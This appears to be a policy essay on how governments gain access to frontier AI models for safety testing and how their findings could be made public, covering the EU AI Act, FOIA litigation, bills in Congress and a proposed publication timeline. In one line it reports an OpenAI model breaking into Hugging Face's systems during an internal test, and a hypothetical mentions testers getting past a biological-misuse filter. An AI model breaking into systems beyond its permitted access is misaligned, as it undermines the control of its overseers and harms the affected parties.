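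The European Commission can demand source code and access to a model through the developer's ordinary programming interface or other technical means. It has to explain the legal basis and purpose of the request and set a deadline. If a developer doesn't provide access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

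These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable, a year after developers' obligations began. Four months is too short a time to show whether the Commission will use them often or how a large American developer would respond to a demand it disliked.

The power could give testers much deeper access than buying a model would, but usually not before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so the AI Office will usually be testing a model that people already use. A developer could also keep a model out of Europe, as Anthropic initially did with Mythos 5.1. The Commission might still have been able to demand access to the underlying model if Anthropic was selling Fable 5.1 in Europe.

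Forcing developers to cooperate may also make them less helpful. A fine can force a company to hand over a model, and the Commission can require documents, but it is harder to force engineers to suggest where testers should look. A company that expects an investigation to end in a penalty will probably have lawyers check its answers. The weekly meetings between OpenAI and AISI in 2025 would be hard to reproduce under a legal order.

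However, legal obligations don't always produce shallow tests. Anthropic uses outside evaluators as part of its framework for complying with California's AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Before release, it gives them deep access, letting them test versions of its models with and without the training that makes the models refuse harmful requests. Anthropic chooses these evaluators, so they can't replace a government's own testers.

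Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to publish its findings, and the Act's confidentiality rules could make it cautious about doing so. The EU has gone further than Britain and the United States on access to models but hasn't settled whether the public will see the results. It could add a publication duty with less risk of losing access than Britain or the United States would face, because a developer that objected would still have to provide its model or stop selling it in Europe.

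### Access as a condition of sale

A government could also make access a condition for something the developer wants. In the mildest version, ministries would buy AI products only from developers that had lent the underlying model to the state evaluator and agreed to let it publish its findings. This needs no power to enter a company or seize a model, and a developer that values government contracts would have a reason to provide deep access early.

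Purchasing conditions don't affect companies that have no government business to lose. A Chinese lab that gives away its weights doesn't need American contracts, and a company with mostly private customers might decide that a damaging report would cost it more than the contracts are worth. They also work poorly if the government has other reasons to exclude a developer. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so a promise of more defence business would have been a weak incentive.

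A stronger rule would bar developers from selling a model, or from releasing it at all, until the evaluator had tested it, as some proposals in Congress would. This is the only one of these approaches that reliably gives the evaluator access before the public has the model. The law could also specify what that access includes, such as a version without safeguards and enough time for manual tests. A developer that refused would lose its market, so it could no longer keep a report private by threatening to withdraw.

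Requiring government permission before release would delay models and give the state a much larger role. Thorough tests can take several weeks, and a shortage of testers could hold up every company's releases at once. Customers might also take permission to sell a model as a government guarantee of its safety, though AISI has said the science can't support one. A minister who could delay a release would have a new way to favour or punish companies, so the law would need a deadline after which the developer could go ahead even if the evaluator hadn't finished.

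A small market has less bargaining power than a large one. If only Britain imposed the condition, a developer could release its model elsewhere and delay the British release, and Britain would still face the same risk of cyberattacks from abroad. The United States could impose the condition more effectively, because most of the leading developers are American and could hardly abandon their home market.

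Even a strict condition of sale would miss models that developers use only inside the company. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during an internal test. To cover such models, a law would have to tie access to a stage of development or a level of ability instead of a sale, and evaluators would have to know the models existed. A voluntary agreement can cover an internal model without meeting either requirement, so a government has a reason to keep cooperating with developers even if it can also compel them.

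## Who could make a government publish its own findings

A publication duty would bind the government, which normally also enforces the law. This can work badly, as it did when the FDA and NIH did little about missing trial results. An effective law would therefore need an enforcer outside the ministry that runs the tests, or a rule that works without one.

### Research that departments kept waiting

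In 2016 Stephen Sedley, a retired Court of Appeal judge, led an inquiry for the charity Sense about Science into British government research that was published late or not at all. The government was spending about £2.5 billion a year on research to inform policy. Only four of 24 departments kept a database of the studies they had commissioned. Sedley called the unrecorded studies "ghost research", and because of them he could not work out how many studies were missing.

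Under the official protocol for government social research, departments were already supposed to publish research within 12 weeks of agreeing the final version. But the environment department took about eight months to publish a review of food banks that it had received in 2013. The review found no evidence for a minister's suggestion that more people were using food banks because there were more of them. The department attributed the delay to quality checks.

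The inquiry is better evidence of disorder than of deliberate suppression, because outsiders can't tell whether an official is hiding a late report or has forgotten it. Sedley recommended a central public register of commissioned research, a commitment to prompt publication in contracts, and the release of each policy together with the research behind it.

The government did not turn these recommendations into legal duties. The Cabinet Office and the Treasury later set up an Evaluation Registry, an online list of departments' evaluations of their own policies, which is a partial version of Sedley's register. It does not cover AISI's tests of companies' models, because those are not evaluations of government policy. The 12-week limit is still only guidance, and nobody outside government can enforce it.

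### The Protect Democracy case

In its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked for the White House's voluntary framework for testing AI models. It sent the request on 7 August 2026 to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and part of the Commerce Department.

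Protect Democracy asked for the text of the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority behind it. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws. It did not ask for any test results. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began the lawsuit, adds that the group is not seeking the classified benchmarks or the threshold at which a model is covered. Even if the group won everything it asked for, the public would therefore learn how the testing programme works but not what the testers found.

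According to a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026), the cyber director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". It gave no date. The group sued on 1 September and, in its *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), asked the court to order faster processing. It argued that developers released new models every few weeks, so the records could be out of date before an ordinary lawsuit ended.

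The science office then produced 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. The group gave a copy to the AI critic Gary Marcus, who described the pages in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The first page showed little except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, were part of the conversation.

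On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report with the court, in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework, the terms companies had received for GOLD EAGLE, the legal authority for both, and documents identifying the "trusted partners" that get early access to a model. The group's lead lawyer told Marcus that she expected to agree on a timetable very soon, and The Information reported that the sides reached an agreement that month.

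The refusal came on 30 October, in a letter from the cyber director's office on behalf of all four agencies. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the agencies had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would not release any part of them:

- A seven-page framework dated 31 July. The agencies cited national security, a law on sharing cyber security information, and privileges for internal government advice.
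- A seven-page draft of an executive order dated 24 May, which they offered as the record of the programme's legal authority. They withheld it as privileged advice.
- Twenty-eight emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before its release. The agencies argued that the names came from companies' confidential customer lists, and also cited national security and the cyber security law.

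Some of these grounds look open to challenge. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, but in August a White House official had told Axios the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified some or all of it since then, or the official may have been wrong. The claim that the framework is internal advice is also harder to defend because the government has shown it to companies. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that agencies could not use the internal advice exemption to hide the final rules they apply. But the seven pages could still be a draft, and the president's own communications have broader protection.

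By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds. Anthropic and OpenAI released at least four new models in the twelve weeks between the request and the refusal.

### Comparing the enforcers

| Enforcer | Can it order publication? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Yes, if someone with a right to sue brings a case | Slow, and cautious about national security |
| Legislatures | Yes, by passing a law; committees can also demand documents | The majority party usually decides whether to act |
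| Auditors and inspectors general | No, but they can examine records and report failures | Someone else has to act on the report |
| UK Information Commissioner | Yes, for information that somebody has requested | Ministers can sometimes override the decision, and most security material is exempt |
| An evaluator with statutory independence | It can publish its own findings | It may still want to keep developers happy |

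Courts have the most direct power. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's summary of the rules, a judge considers an agency's refusal to release records afresh, the agency has to justify it, and the judge can order the records released. But a case can begin only after a request has failed, and agencies are slow to answer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that Americans made a record 1.7 million requests in the 2025 financial year and that the backlog was the largest ever. The Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request.

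Even a judge who is firm with the government may not be able to release a document. In October 2025, civil liberties groups requested a legal memo on military strikes against boats suspected of carrying drugs. The government objected to telling the judge, in private, who had seen the memo. The judge, Engelmayer (2026), called the government's arguments "baseless" in *Opinion & Order*. But he had already held that the president's privilege might protect the whole memo, so the groups could still receive none of it a year after their request.

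Congress can also prevent courts from ordering the release of records. Law360's *9th Circ. Says Congress Kept NSA Report Outside FOIA* describes an appeals court ruling that let the NSA withhold an almost 60-year-old report about the USS Liberty, an American ship attacked in 1967. Since the NSA helps run the classified AI tests, Congress would have to specify how a publication law interacts with older laws that protect the agency's records.

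Another difficulty is who may sue. *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (2026) reports that in August the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by several states to a presidential directive, holding that the disputed sections did not require or forbid anything "of anyone outside the executive branch". A publication duty would also bind only the government, so officials might try the same argument. Congress could answer it by giving every person a right to receive an overdue report. In 1998 the Supreme Court allowed voters to sue for information they claimed a statute entitled them to see.

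Legislatures can create such a right but are less reliable at enforcing it case by case. British MPs asked in 2024 which models AISI had tested, and ministers declined to name them. Budd and Khanna could only write letters about the June 2026 halt. The majority on a committee also controls what the committee debates. At a June 2026 meeting on AI bills, a Democrat on the House science committee said Republicans had threatened to withdraw a bill if she proposed an amendment on data centres, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

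Auditors can examine records that outsiders can't see. The inspector general's audit of NIH identified missing trial results, and Britain's National Audit Office has a legal right to see departments' documents, but neither office can order a department to publish a report. American inspectors general also have limited protection from the administration they audit. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued. The treasury and defence secretaries can also stop their inspectors general from conducting certain audits on security grounds, though they have to notify Congress.

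Britain's Information Commissioner can order a department to release information, and appealing to the commissioner costs less than going to court. In 2014 the environment department published a report, with 63 redactions, on the effects of shale gas on rural areas. The commissioner ordered the department to release the full version, which it did on 1 July 2015, two days after councillors in Lancashire had voted on a major fracking application.

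Several exemptions would also limit the commissioner's power over AI evaluations. A department can refuse a request if it already intends to publish the information later and the delay is reasonable and in the public interest. Information that comes from or relates to the intelligence agencies is exempt without any public-interest test. Ministers can also override some of the commissioner's orders, although in 2015 the Supreme Court made it harder for them to override a tribunal.

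If an independent body evaluated AI models, nobody would have to force a ministry to publish the findings. Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because accident investigators might have to criticise the department. An AI law could similarly give the evaluator its own budget, the power to publish without a minister's approval and a head who serves a fixed term. The evaluator would still need developers' help, though, and might withhold findings to keep it, so it would also need a duty to publish. A president might also dismiss its leaders, as Trump dismissed a member of the safety board in 2025.

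A fixed release schedule can protect a publication even when the law does little to protect the official in charge. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. The bureau still published the next month's figures on time.

### What the bills in Congress would disclose

Members of Congress have proposed several laws on government testing of AI, but have presented them mainly as ways to make developers disclose more. The simplest bill would establish CAISI in law, under the name Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, about two weeks after the reported halt to the centre's publications. Roll Call describes a debate about money and staff. The bill would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising this to $100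 million and removing a limit on the number of technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both proposals.

Obernolte also sponsored the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require developers to produce model cards and risk-management frameworks, report incidents and undergo independent audits. The requirements would depend on the developer's size. The Institute for Law & AI explains that a similar earlier draft, from June, would have made companies publish their safety frameworks and put CAISI in charge of a system of private auditors.

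By December, Lori Trahan had proposed a revised FRONTIER Act. Transformer reported that this version, like its two main rivals, would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. One rival, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

The other, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November and were still taking advice on the text. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the bill would provide for safety frameworks, incident reports, "increased transparency from frontier labs" and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model.

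None of these accounts mentions a duty on the government to publish its own test results, a rule on redacting them or a deadline. They are short summaries, so they could have left out such a clause. But neither the SAFE AI Act announcement nor the summary of the original FRONTIER Act describes publishing government findings as an aim of the bill.

The omission would matter more under these bills than it does now, because a regulator that can block a model has more power to misuse. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "due process", which should help the developer learn the government's reasons and contest them. But customers who lose access to a model, as Fable 5's customers did in June, would need a public report to learn those reasons.

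The bill on CAISI would be the easiest place to add a publication duty, since it already defines the evaluator's job. But a duty in that bill alone would not cover tests by other agencies.

### A rule that publishes by default

Under freedom-of-information law, a record usually stays secret until somebody asks for it, waits and perhaps sues. A publication law should instead make a report public unless someone justifies a delay before the report is due for release. The duty to publish should apply to every government body that evaluates AI models, because otherwise officials could avoid it by moving tests to an exempt agency.

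The evaluator should enter each evaluation in a register when testing starts, so that no one can hide the whole evaluation if the result is bad. For an unreleased model, the public entry would contain only a code number, the start date and the type of risk. An outside reviewer would receive the model's name and the test plan. The evaluator could also publish a digital fingerprint of the plan, a short string of characters calculated from the file. If anyone changed the plan afterwards, its fingerprint would no longer match the published one. AISI already prepares most of this internally.

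The evaluator should publish a headline result within two weeks of the model's release, with no option to postpone. Two weeks is ambitious but realistic, judging by how quickly CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2. The methods and scores could follow eight weeks after release, to give staff time to check them.

The developer should have ten working days to point out errors and secrets in a draft. If it doesn't reply, the evaluator should publish the report. If it objects and the two sides can't agree, the evaluator should publish the objections with the full report.

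Every redaction should come with a written reason, the name of the office that asked for it and an end date. Protect Democracy received a list of reasons only after it sued. If officials had to give reasons at the time, they would find it harder to redact a page out of caution and justify it later. A reviewer could also check whether the reason fits the passage, using the tests for trade secrets and security described earlier.

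That reviewer should sit outside the ministry and decide disputes within ten working days. The US Congress created such a body in 1992, though an AI board would need to work much faster. The five members of the Assassination Records Review Board decided whether agencies could keep records about President Kennedy's murder secret. The president could overrule the board on the executive branch's records, but the agencies could not.

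Finally, the report should become public automatically when a delay ends. The reviewer should hold a copy and publish it if the evaluator does not, so that an official can't block it by doing nothing. The Kennedy law similarly required the remaining records to be released by October 2017, unless the president certified that disclosure would do more harm than good. The government released many records, but Trump and then Biden approved further delays, and agencies were still releasing pages in 2025. An AI law should therefore allow one extension of 90 days, and require the president or prime minister to sign and publish the reason for any further extension.

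Under automatic release, a missed deadline could make a dangerous document public, so the law should exempt working attack prompts, instructions for making weapons and similar details. In the United States, the president could also argue that the Constitution gives him control over classified information. The evaluator can reduce both problems by writing the main result in unclassified form from the start.

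### One evaluation from start to publication

Suppose a developer gives a state evaluator access to a closed model in March 2027 and plans to release the model in April. The evaluator tests the model's hacking ability and its potential for biological misuse.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Testing starts. The public register shows a code number and the two types of risk. The reviewer receives the model's name and the test plan. |
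| 25 March | Testing ends. The model has completed a simulated attack in four of ten attempts, and testers have found a way past its biological-misuse filter. They tell the developer about the filter the same day, which starts a 90-day delay on describing the weakness. |
| 31 March | The evaluator sends the developer a draft report. |
| 14 April | The developer corrects an error in the model's version number. It asks the evaluator to remove the filter's design and the attack score. |
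| 16 April | The evaluator agrees to remove the design but not the score. The developer appeals to the reviewer. |
| 20 April | The developer releases the model, and the register entry now shows its name. |
| 29 April | A minister asks for a delay because of trade talks. The law doesn't recognise that reason, so the evaluator records the request and carries on. |
| 30 April | The reviewer rejects the developer's appeal, because a bad score is not a trade secret. |
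| 4 May | The evaluator publishes the headline result: the attack score, the fact that testers got past the filter, and how much access they had. |
| 15 June | The evaluator publishes its methods and remaining scores, the reasons for each redaction and the developer's objections. |
| 23 June | The 90-day delay ends. The developer hasn't repaired the filter, and nobody has asked for an extension. The evaluator does nothing, so the reviewer publishes a general description of the weakness from its own copy, without the prompt. |

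Customers would learn about the weak filter two weeks after the model went on sale, but they would wait another seven weeks to learn what kind of weakness it was. That wait is a real disadvantage if the developer is slow to repair the filter. A shorter delay would help customers but give attackers more time to use the weakness before the repair.

If the developer never released the model, there would be no April date and the later deadlines would not start. The law could then require the evaluator to publish the result a year after testing began, without naming the model. If a security agency thought that even this would identify the model, it could ask the reviewer to include the result in a yearly total instead.

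A government could still order the evaluator to stop before it had written anything, which would leave the reviewer with nothing to publish. But the register would show an evaluation with a start date and no result. Anyone could then ask a court to enforce the deadline, and the judge would not have to examine any secrets to see that the government had missed it.
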